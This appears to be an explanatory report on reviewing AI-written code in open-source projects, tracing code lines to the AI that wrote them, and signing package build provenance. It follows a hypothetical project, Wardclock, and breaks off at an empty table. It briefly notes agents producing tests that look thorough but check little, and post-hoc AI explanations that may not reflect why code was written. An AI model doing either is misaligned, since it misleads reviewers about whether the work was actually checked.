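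Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* that ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, ended its paid contributor program in November 2026. Gooding describes the decision as part of a wider tightening of rules at projects such as Rust and the game engine Godot, whose maintainers had said AI-generated submissions were exhausting them. Paying for contributions makes less sense when they are plentiful and reviewers are scarce. But payment can also keep experienced people who are able to review on a project.

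### Who gets shut out

Restrictions on outsiders shorten the review queue, but they also exclude reasonable submissions. Suppose that 40 of the 60 weekly pull requests come from outsiders. A team that refuses them has only 20 left to review and plenty of spare time. If a quarter of the 60 are slop, the team is turning away at least 25 reasonable submissions a week, even if all 15 bad ones came from outsiders.

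*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-co-authored pull requests came from people who had not previously owned any of the project's code. Some of them are probably seeking credit, and others are probably making a first contribution that they couldn't have managed without help. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start. More maintainers said that newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less, and the people who review the code also do the mentoring.

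GitHub admits that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors most, so it makes them optional. Nobody has measured how many newcomers projects have lost this way. The loss would take time to notice, because someone whom tldraw or Ghostty turns away this year might not have become a maintainer for several years. At a project like Wardclock, which has one maintainer who works in the evenings, one such person could double the hours available for review.

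Requiring a short discussion before anyone submits code is probably the best compromise for most small projects. Contributors have to put in some effort before the maintainer does, as they once did on mailing lists, but newcomers can still take part. An agent can write the opening message too, and the maintainer still has to read it, but that takes much less time than reviewing a patch.

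## Do reviewers understand the AI-written changes they approve?

Reviewers often understand the AI-written changes they approve only in part, though nobody has measured whether they understand them less well than human-written ones. There is little evidence that reviewers read a change less carefully when they know an AI wrote it. There is better evidence that submitters understand their own changes less well when they use an AI. In experiments, people who produced code with an AI found fewer faults in it and remembered less about it than people who wrote their code themselves.

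### A review on record and a review that could find the fault

Wardclock's review log shows that Tomas read the diff, asked a question and approved the change. To catch the fault, he would have had to notice that the new code always chooses the first 1:30 of the night and realize that a hospital might need the second. We can't tell from the log whether he thought about this and missed the fault or never thought about it.

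Studies of pull requests mostly count recorded reviews. Measuring what a reviewer could have caught requires experiments with known faults. Human review could become less effective because reviewers spend less time on each change, trust code that looks finished, or lack the knowledge that comes from writing it.

### Time and attention

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, and with less discussion. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, but that they received more comments than human ones. The differences were negligible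 in size. Time to merge includes time spent waiting in the queue as well as time spent on review.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. They warn that some of their results reverse when the method changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

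Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset. That sounds alarming, but their comparison within the same repositories is less so. Recalculated as shares of all pull requests, their counts are:

| Who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
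|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

At least one person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of the comments people left on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the human ones. A reviewer may read the code carefully before telling an agent to fix a failing test, but doesn't have to. Someone may also have read a pull request that has no recorded review, since developers can read a change without leaving a comment.

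Reviewers may become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. Inline comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Over roughly the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell.

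The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out an improvement in the agents' code. Better code would also explain all three trends, because it would get more approvals and need fewer comments without changing the figures for human code. The approval rate tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which favors habituation, although both increase together for any one reviewer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found no decline in four measures of how varied, specific and actionable the comments were.

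These findings are compatible with the fall in unreviewed merges, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' changes while each reviewer approves them more readily.

### Trust in code that looks finished

Clean code and a thorough description used to suggest that the author had taken care, but an agent can produce both in minutes, so they are now weak evidence that anyone understands the change. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Two of its propositions, which they present as claims to test, are that polished code makes reviewers look less deeply and that skepticism about AI makes them look harder.

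Reviewers who know that AI wrote a change say they are warier of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about changes that had passed automated checks. If a person had written a refactoring that supposedly left the program's behavior unchanged, 52.3% would probably accept it without further explanation, compared with 19.7% if an AI had written it. The AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

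Reviewers' behavior is less clear-cut than their self-reports. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the original code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference came from the label alone.

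Participants looked at labeled code for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but the label did not change the length of their eye movements, which tend to be shorter when people read closely. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

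Suspicion of AI-written code can help reviewers. One participant said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI stands out as odd. A reviewer with that attitude would question things in an AI's change that they would let pass in a colleague's. But the reviewer has to know that AI was involved, and if Ines deleted her disclosure trailer, Tomas may not know.

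None of these studies isolates the effect of polish. To do that, researchers would have to plant the same fault in tidy and untidy versions of the same code and compare how often reviewers approve each.

### What people learn by writing code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on finding faults. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method without AI, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then put four or five faults into each method, using prepared code for the third, and asked the participants to find them.

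| Code being checked | Faults found | Estimated time per fault | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The AI saved about ten minutes of programming on average and added about thirty seconds to the later search, so it saved time overall on these small tasks. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

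The experiment probably overstates how much writing code helps people find their own mistakes. The researchers inserted the faults after the code was working, so participants could find them by remembering the original lines. Participants said they had done this for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Remembering the code doesn't help with a mistake that was there from the start. If Ines had written the 1:30 mistake herself, she would have remembered it as correct.

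The third row of the table applies to Tomas whoever wrote the change, because he is seeing it for the first time. AI affects the submitter's check, which comes before his. Suppose that authors and reviewers miss faults independently, at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 faults, 38 would get through if the submitter wrote the code, 66 if the submitter produced it with a chatbot, and 331 if the submitter never checked it. Real misses are not independent, since a subtle fault is hard for everyone to spot, so the true numbers would be closer together. Even so, a submitter who doesn't check the code could matter much more than a reviewer who is slightly less attentive.

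Coding agents may widen the gap, because they leave less for the user to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a website with an agent to people who built one with a chatbot. When asked to recognize their own code, chatbot users scored 96% and agent users about 59%. When asked what parts of it were for, they scored 86% and about 63%. Agent users also produced longer and more complex code, apparently because they completed more of the task, so they had more to remember.

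People who learn programming with AI may also be less able to review code later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior developers who had to learn Trio, a Python library new to them. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant for the coding task, then quizzed everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

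Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as those without AI. Two people who generated the code and then asked about it averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the stronger learners may have asked better questions.

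The quiz also came right after the task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh (2026) tested students again after 48 hours. Students who had used ChatGPT did better than the others on the programming itself (89% against 69%), but they remembered less of it immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and were still behind on the second test.

Other trials have had conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and a set of trials with 1,222 people in which assistance lowered later performance by about 0.42. In both, people who used AI for explanations or hints did better than those who had it do the work. None of this shows that experienced maintainers are losing the ability to review. Tomas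 learned to program before coding agents existed, so the question is more pressing for whoever takes over from him.

### What a reviewer can ask the author

A reviewer who doesn't understand a human-written change can ask why the author chose this approach, what else they tried, and what they assumed about the people who use the program. The answers often include information that isn't in the repository. A programmer who had fixed the crash by hand might have told Tomas that she considered rejecting ambiguous times but decided against it because her hospital's messages can't be sent twice. He could then have asked which 1:30 those messages referred to.

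When a model session wrote the change, Tomas has the code, its tests, the commit message and whatever Ines knows. He can ask a new session to explain the code, but without the original conversation it can only interpret the code, as he could himself. If Ines reopens the original session, the model can use the earlier conversation, but it still generates a new explanation, which may not be the reason the code was written that way. People also give tidier reasons afterwards than they had at the time, but they can add what they know about the hospital.

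In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 38% of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. Of the 200 who described changes in their own practice, about 60% mentioned asking for things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use, or someone to own the code afterwards. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also reports on 239 practitioners, found that they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes.

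In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch contributor ezyang advises maintainers to send an unclear change from an outsider back to its author rather than puzzle over it, or to ask an agent about it if they plan to take the change over. Sending it back works when the author understands the change. When Tomas sent a change back, the reply was a paragraph from the agent.

### Whether prompts and session logs fill the gap

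One remedy is to save the prompts and the full session log, which can show what Ines asked for, which files the agent opened, which tests failed and which fixes it abandoned. In the eye-tracking experiment, the labels included a prompt, and 14 of the 32 participants said they had used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping prompts available on demand, along with the whole conversation when there was more than one prompt.

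But the prompt may not include the decision that matters. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in code from two models and found that gaps in the prompt caused 43.6% to 46.7% of the bugs a person could have spotted from a description of the code. The model had filled the gap with a plausible choice that the user never confirmed. If Ines asked only for the crash to stop, comparing the faulty fix with her prompt would reveal no conflict.

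The full log might not help either. The agent read through Wardclock's repository before changing eleven lines, so the log would be far longer than the change, and most of it would be file contents and test output. If the agent never considered the second 1:30, the log would contain nothing about it, and Tomas would notice the omission only if he had already thought of the problem.

A short description of what the finished code does may be more useful. In the same study, a plain-language description of the code's behavior would have shown 156 of 191 bugs from one model and 169 of 203 from the other. The researchers judged that in 86% to 90% of those cases, a user could spot the problem from one line of the description and the few lines around it. For Wardclock, that line would be "If 1:30 happens twice, the first is used," and a nurse could see what was wrong with it.

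The description has to be based on what the code does, because a summary of what the agent meant to do could repeat its mistake. It also has to cover the awkward cases while staying short enough that people read it. For most projects, it is probably sensible to put a few lines of description in the pull request and keep the log for investigations, when someone already knows what to look for.

### The case that little has changed

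Reviewers never fully understood large human-written programs either, so comparing AI-era review with a careful expert who understands every line sets a standard that few projects ever met. Duma and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary reviews were brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. In their own data, over a third of human pull requests had no recorded review. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people missed a third of the faults in unfamiliar code, even though it was a single short method and they knew it contained faults.

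On this view, projects have always relied heavily on tests and small changes. A test keeps checking the code after everyone has forgotten how it works, and a reviewer can understand eleven lines without understanding the whole program. Both still work when AI writes the code. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they now ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, and ezyang suggests that projects should invest in automatic verification where people don't need to understand the code.

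Tests provide independent assurance only if, unlike Wardclock's, they don't share the code's assumptions. A human author can write a test with that flaw too, but an agent can produce many of them quickly. Some reviewers in the Rahman and Alam survey complained of tests that looked thorough but checked very little. It helps if someone other than the author, or at least a separate session that hasn't seen the fix, writes the expected results first. Adding an AI reviewer is less certain to help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews did not help experts find more serious faults.

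The review records and eye-tracking results mostly suggest that reviewers behave much as they did before. The comprehension experiments suggest that some understanding has been lost, mainly among the people who submit code. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension, but the study was too small to rule one out. The rise in approvals is consistent with unchanged reviewer behavior if agents' code got better, but it may reflect a loss of understanding if the code did not.

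To separate these explanations, researchers could collect real changes by people and by agents, including some with faults discovered only later. Maintainers would review them without knowing who wrote which. For each change, a reviewer would get either no extra help, a chance to question the submitter, the session log, or a short description of the code's behavior. Researchers would then compare the number of faults found per hour, counting false alarms too.

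To reliably detect a difference between reviewers finding 67% of faults in one condition and 57% in another, such a study would need about 365 attempts to find a fault in each condition, or nearly 1,500 across all four. It would need even more because attempts by the same person are not independent. The researchers should also return after six months and ask the reviewers to repair something in the code they approved.

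## How can a line of code be traced to the AI system that wrote it?

The most reliable way to trace a line is for the coding agent to record which lines it wrote as it writes them, and for other tools to update that record whenever the code changes. Git's ordinary history records the account behind each commit, which isn't enough because one commit can mix human and AI text. Without a record of which lines the agent wrote, people have to infer the origin from the code itself, which is much less reliable and seldom identifies a particular model.

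### Where Git's own history falls short

Git's blame command shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, with the author's name and the date. It would show Ines's name for all eleven lines of the Wardclock fix, whether she or the agent typed them. If Tomas later corrected the spacing on one line, blame would show his name there instead.

Projects can add information about AI to the commit. A disclosure trailer names the tool but applies to the whole commit. An agent with its own account, such as GitHub Copilot's, appears as the author of every line it commits, and git blame may then leave out the person who asked for the change. Martian Software, a programmer's blog, describes a compromise in which a short script starts the agent and adds its name to the developer's in the author field, so git blame shows both and a human stays accountable. The script works only if the agent makes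 the commit. It also fails when someone squashes several commits into one, because either all the lines get the AI label or none do, depending on who commits.

### Recording authorship line by line

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, tracks individual lines in four steps:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the previous one to the human.
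2. Just after the edit, it saves another checkpoint and attributes the new changes to the agent.
3. When the developer commits, it turns the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and attaches the list to the commit as a Git note.
4. To look up a line later, it uses blame to find the commit and the line's number at that time, then checks the commit's note.

A Git note is an annotation attached to a commit without changing it. Git AI's notes list the line ranges that each agent session wrote, the agent and model, the human who ran the session, and a link to its transcript. The August 2026 scan of the most-depended-on packages did not download such notes, so its count of declared AI use omits any use that developers recorded only in them.

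Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for these records, so that different agents and tools can share them. Cursor published version 0.1.0 as a draft for comment in January 2026, and it was still at that version in late November. A record lists line ranges and can label each one as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the commit, the model, a link to the conversation, and a hash of the text, which is a short code that changes if the text does.

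All of those extra details are optional, so a record can be valid even if it shows only that some AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without identifying the system. The draft's own sample records would fail a strict check, because they use the version number 0.1.0 and the draft's schema accepts only version numbers with two parts.

In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) listed Git AI and the coding agents Cline and OpenCode as early supporters of Agent Trace, and advised teams that use agents to assess such tools. Git AI has since become part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show that Codex is worth its cost. Agent Trace and Git AI therefore both come from companies that sell coding agents. An employer measuring productivity also needs less detail than someone investigating a fault. The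 open formats at least let other tools read the records, such as TraceVault, which includes code for reading Git AI's notes.

### Following a forty-line change

Suppose Ines later adds a forty-line file to Wardclock. She writes lines 1 to 8 and 34 to 40, and the agent writes the 25 lines in between. In simplified form, the Git AI note on her commit would be:

```
clock_change.py
    session_7  9-33

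session_7: agent, model, Ines, link to transcript
```

An Agent Trace record could hold the same range, with the commit's identifier and a hash of the 25 lines.

Tomas then edits lines 20 to 24, which the agent had written, in a second commit. The first note stays correct because its line numbers refer to the file as it was at that commit. But a lookup for line 22 now leads to Tomas's commit, where the note marks the line as human. The records now attribute 20 lines to the agent and 20 to people. This may understate the agent's contribution, since Tomas might have changed only one name in each line. In that case, Agent Trace's "mixed" label would be more accurate. If Tomas doesn't use Git AI, his commit has no note, and people could easily mistake five lines of unknown origin for human ones.

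When Tomas accepts the pull request, he squashes the two commits into one. The new commit has a new identifier, so neither note applies to it. Git AI has to build a new note that lists lines 9 to 19 and 25 to 33. The Agent Trace draft leaves the handling of squashes and other merges to implementers.

Finally, a developer of the message reader copies all forty lines into that project. Git AI can follow code copied within a project, according to its version 1.0 announcement, but Wardclock's notes stay in Wardclock's repository. An Agent Trace hash might help someone match the copy to the original if they had both records and the text was the same. A hash of the agent's original 25 lines would no longer match, because Tomas edited five of them. If the developer had an agent do the copying, the new project's record would probably credit that agent with all forty lines, including those Ines wrote.

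| Event | Git blame | Disclosure trailer | Line-level note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines commits | Ines, 40 lines | AI helped with the commit | AI 25, human 15 |
| Tomas edits five lines | Ines 35, Tomas 5 | Still on Ines's commit | AI 20, human 20 |
| Tomas squashes the commits | One name, 40 lines | Survives if the new message keeps it | AI 20, human 20, if the tool rebuilds the note |
| Another project copies the file | The copier, 40 lines | Gone | Gone |

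### Missing and false labels

Line-level records need constant upkeep. Git AI's *Changelog* describes cases where squash merges and pull requests from copied repositories lost notes or attached them to the wrong commits. When updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed how those agents report their edits, AI edits went unrecorded without warning until Git AI was updated to match. In repositories that receive about a thousand commits an hour, some updates to the notes never arrived because so many people were making them at once. The developers have fixed these problems or offered workarounds, but records from before the fixes may still have gaps.

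Labels can also be false without anyone intending to deceive. In spring 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, credited Copilot as co-author of commits that developers had made without it, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool that an employer had not approved.

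An unsigned trailer or note is ordinary text, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the label is true.

### Inferring the origin from the code

A classifier learns from examples of human and AI code. It gives each new piece of code a score and flags the code if the score passes a chosen threshold. Writing-style fingerprinting uses similar methods to distinguish one author from another. Fahad and colleagues list the usual evidence, such as how an author names variables, writes comments, nests loops and organizes the logic. Some newer systems use a neural network to find the patterns automatically.

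To recognize agents by their coding style, researchers need examples of each agent's code, and a new model can make those examples out of date. An agent's style also may not identify the model it used. In Agent Trace's sample record, Cursor used a Claude model for one file and a GPT model for another. Many projects also run a formatter that gives everyone's code the same layout, which removes some of the stylistic evidence.

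A classifier that does well on a test set can still fail on a real project, as existing detectors did on go-github's code from 2021. Git AI's developers reject detection altogether, and the developers of agentdiff, which records authorship line by line, call detection unreliable on code. Both groups have an interest in people choosing records over detectors, but the go-github result supports their doubts about detection.

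#### Watermarks

A watermark is a deliberate pattern added to code as a model generates it, which someone with the secret key can test for. Most earlier schemes slightly change the odds of choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), which requires access to the inside of the model. Code also leaves little room for such changes, since one wrong character can break a program, so some schemes alter only names and values.

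PromptMark, which Fahad and colleagues built, uses written instructions instead, so people can use it with commercial models. The secret key selects a set of "green" letters, and the model is instructed to start variable names and comments with them. The detector counts the names and comments that start with a green letter and calculates how likely that count would be by chance.

Suppose 60% of the names in ordinary code start with a green letter, which is within the range the researchers aimed for. If names were independent, the chance that n names would all start with green letters would be 0.6^n, or 7.8% for five names and 0.6% for ten. A small change like the Wardclock fix might contain too few new names to test, even if the model followed the instructions perfectly. In a project where naming habits put the natural rate at 80%, ten out of ten would happen by chance 11% of the time, so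 the researchers recommend measuring the rate in the developer's own code.

PromptMark was tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with two standard sets of short Python exercises. In most configurations, it detected more than 90% of the watermarked code and wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of other code. The watermarked code still worked correctly in about 90% of cases. Both models date from 2025, and current models may follow the naming instructions more or less closely. A positive result shows only that the code matches a particular key, so it identifies a model only if each model has its own key. PromptMark also can't detect unwatermarked AI code.

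#### Searching the training data

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes HybridSourceTracker (HST), a system that searches a model's training data for code that resembles the generated code. This can help with questions of credit and licensing.

HST first converts a fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers and finds the 100 stored snippets with the most similar numbers. It then ranks those 100 using Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing breaks code into overlapping runs of five characters, computes a hash of each, and keeps some of the hashes. Snippets that share more hashes with the fragment rank higher. HST needs the first step because Winnowing alone takes too long on training sets with billions of snippets.

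The researchers scored each search by the position of the true source: 1 if it came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. They then averaged the scores over searches of 100,000 snippets, with randomly changed names in some of the fragments:

| Fragment length | Average number of lines | HST | Winnowing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 10.5% | 20.4% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.9% | 68.3% |
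| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 95.4% | 91.3% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 99.3% | 97.8% |

OLMoTrace, a system that looks for exact matches, scored only 44.3% on 60-token fragments with changed names, because every changed name interrupts the match.

Wardclock's eleven lines would be long enough for HST, but the scores apply to text that is in the collection. The researchers cut their test fragments directly from the stored files rather than using model output, and they left out fragments with added, deleted or rewritten statements. HST returns its best matches even when the model copied nothing, so a match doesn't prove copying. It also doesn't show which model wrote the code, since many models may have trained on the same file.

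HST also needs access to the training data, which many AI companies don't release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary isn't detailed enough to search for a particular snippet of code.

### When the detector is right and the accusation is wrong

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about half the code it flags. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 5% of human code will flag 450 AI functions and 475 human ones, so 49% of its flags are correct.

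In general, the share of correct flags is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of code that AI wrote, t is the share of AI code the detector catches, and f is the share of human code it wrongly flags. With t at 90%, the results for 10,000 functions are:

| AI share (p) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
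| 50% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

The last row could apply to a watermark. If AI wrote 5% of the functions and only a tenth of those carried the watermark, the detector would be looking for 0.5% of all functions. With an error rate like the one in go-github, a flag is almost useless. If AI wrote 5% of the functions, a detector that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 82% of human code would be correct in only 6% of its flags.

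As AI writes more of the code, a flag is more likely to be correct, but an unflagged function is also more likely to be AI-written. About 1 in 180 unflagged functions is AI-written when AI wrote 5% of all functions, rising to nearly 1 in 10 when it wrote half.

Detectors are better at estimating totals than at judging one person's work, provided someone has measured their error rates on similar code. In the first example, the detector flags 9.25% of all functions. Subtracting the 5% false-flag rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-flag rates gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%, the true AI share. A maintainer could also ask a contributor about flagged code, but a flag is far too weak as evidence to justify a ban.

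### Choosing a method

For most projects, a line-level record is probably the best choice if contributors will install the tool. If they won't, a disclosure trailer is an easy fallback. The other methods are mainly useful when no record exists or when the question is about copying.

| Method | What it can label | Effect of normal editing | Resistance to false claims | Privacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
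| Disclosure trailer | A commit | A squash can remove it | Low | Reveals the tool | Almost none |
| Agent account | A commit | A squash can remove it | Higher if the hosting site runs the agent | Reveals the tool | Setting up the account |
| Git AI or Agent Trace record | A line | Survives if tools keep it current | Low unless signed | May expose prompts | Installation and upkeep |
| Classifier or style fingerprint | Usually a function or file | Edits and formatting weaken it | Needs no label, but can accuse the wrong person | Needs only the code | Retraining for new models |
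| Watermark | Code with enough names | Renaming weakens it | Depends on keeping the key secret | Needs only the code | Some loss of correctness |
| Training-data search | About four lines or more | Tolerates some renaming | Finds similar code, not the author | Needs the code and training data | Building a huge index |

Privacy is the hardest problem for line-level records, because the most useful evidence, prompts and transcripts, is also the most sensitive. When Ines asked for the Wardclock fix, she might have pasted in a real message containing a patient's details. Dotset Labs' tool stores prompts in Git notes, which travel with the repository. Git AI keeps transcripts outside the repository, and on its company platform only a transcript's creator can read it in full. This protects the patient better, but an investigator may find only a dead link if Ines has left her job or deleted the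 session.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures are especially useful for Git notes, because someone can change a note without changing the identifier of the commit it describes. Agentdiff already signs its line-level records.

Two drafts propose standards for signed records, but the IETF, the internet standards body, has not adopted either as a standard. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026) has the signer of a commit sign a hash of the project's files at that commit. If someone else's change lands first and a maintainer then squashes a contributor's commits on top of it, the combined files have a different hash and somebody has to sign again. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers whole agent sessions, including messages, commands and the model's written reasoning.

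A signature can't show that a record is true. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) explains this limit for a system that publishes a hash of each step in an agent's work on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. Outsiders can check that a record existed by a certain time, where it came in the sequence, and which key submitted it, but not whether the prompt was genuine, because the operator could have made up the record before submitting it.

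Santos estimates the fees at $18 to $35 for 10,000 records. A single record would have cost about 30 cents at the price in the last live test, which ran on a network that uses play money. Santos recommends free, established services for people who only need proof of when a record existed.

A signature's value as evidence also depends on who holds the key. If the key is on Ines's computer, the signature shows that her computer signed the record. Attested Delivery's *AI Provenance via git-creep Trailers Injected into SLSA externalParameters*, a small project's design note, reserves its strongest label for agents that run on GitHub's servers, where the platform can issue a short-lived certificate of identity. A signature from the company that runs the model would be good evidence that the model produced a piece of text. Neither the certificate nor the company's signature would show that an unlabeled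 line had no AI help. Signed build records can't show this either, because they start from the finished commit.

### Does it matter which AI wrote a line?

Many developers think the origin of a change is unimportant if the code is good and a person takes responsibility for it. The Linux kernel moved toward this view when it dropped its labeling rule but kept its rule on human responsibility. Labels can also harm contributors if reviewers or employers hold AI use against them, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. A plain "AI" label also becomes less informative as AI use grows. If agents wrote 95% of a project's lines, the label would hardly narrow down where to look for a problem.

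Part of the disagreement is about wording. Attested Delivery argues in a note that Co-authored-by is a claim about authorship, while AI use is a fact about how someone made the change, so the two belong in different commit trailers. That seems right, because separate trailers would let developers disclose a tool without crediting it as an author or giving up responsibility for the change.

The strongest argument for detailed labels is that they would allow something like a product recall. Suppose one version of a model is found to mishandle dates often, and it wrote 2,000 of the 50,000 lines in a hospital product. With complete records, the vendor could start with those 2,000 lines. If the records covered only 60% of them, the vendor would find 1,200 and miss 800. If the mistake had a recognizable form, searching all 50,000 lines would be better, because it would also find the same mistake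 in code written by people. The records help most when a flaw is hard to describe, such as a general misunderstanding of how time zones work.

Researchers also need labels, because most comparisons of the maintenance needed by AI-written and human-written code depend on them. Without labels, it would be hard to tell whether newer agents write code that needs fewer fixes.

In the Wardclock case, the hospital would learn little from a label showing that an AI wrote the line that always picks the first 1:30. With the model's name and version, the hospital could look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Ines's name would be even more useful, because the hospital could ask her whether she had considered the second 1:30.

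## How can a package be traced to its source code and build?

A build platform can sign a record of the commit and instructions it used to make a package, and anyone who installs the package can check the file against that record. But only a minority of packages have such a record, and few users seem to check it. The standard records also have no field for AI authorship.

### From a commit to a signed statement

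The chain depends on hashes. When the build platform finishes a Wardclock package, it computes the file's hash. The company that makes the hospital's software can hash the file it downloaded, and if the two hashes match, it has the same file. The company also needs a signature to verify that the first hash came from the build platform.

Maintainers traditionally signed packages with their own keys. GitHub saw two problems with this when it designed npm's provenance: attackers can sign packages with stolen keys, and a maintainer's signature doesn't link the package to any source code. npm therefore issues provenance only for packages built on a trusted hosted platform, which has access to the commit and the build instructions.

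The signed record is usually a statement in the in-toto format. Each statement gives a file's name and hash, the kind of claim made about the file, and the claim itself, called the predicate. The format supports many kinds of claim, and in-toto's maintainers vet a set of predicates for common uses.

Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the need for a permanent key:

1. The build platform gives the running build a token that identifies its repository and its workflow, the file of build instructions.
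2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
3. The build signs the statement using the certificate.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, which anyone can search.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token for uploads. Tomas tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish Wardclock, and the registry then accepts that workflow's token instead of a password or a long-lived upload key. GitHub (2025) says that trusted publishing on npm also creates provenance automatically. Sigstore describes a similar default on PyPI for projects that use its standard GitHub workflow.

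The convenience of trusted publishing depends on using a supported build service. Datadog Security Labs noted that npm's trusted publishing worked only from machines run by GitHub or GitLab. The EuroPython talk *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) raised the concern that relying on a few large American companies leaves little room for smaller ones.

### One package's record

In simplified form, the build record for the Wardclock fix might be:

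```
subject
    wardclock-2.4.1.tar.gz    sha256: 9f2c...e1
predicate type
    SLSA build provenance, version 1
build definition
    build type:     GitHub Actions workflow
    parameters:     repository  tomas/wardclock
                    workflow    release.yml
                    tag         v2.4.1
    dependencies:   commit 7ab3...04
run details
    builder:        GitHub-hosted machine
    invocation:     run 1182
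```

If the signature is valid and the platform is trustworthy, the company can rely on some conclusions but not others.

| Claim | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
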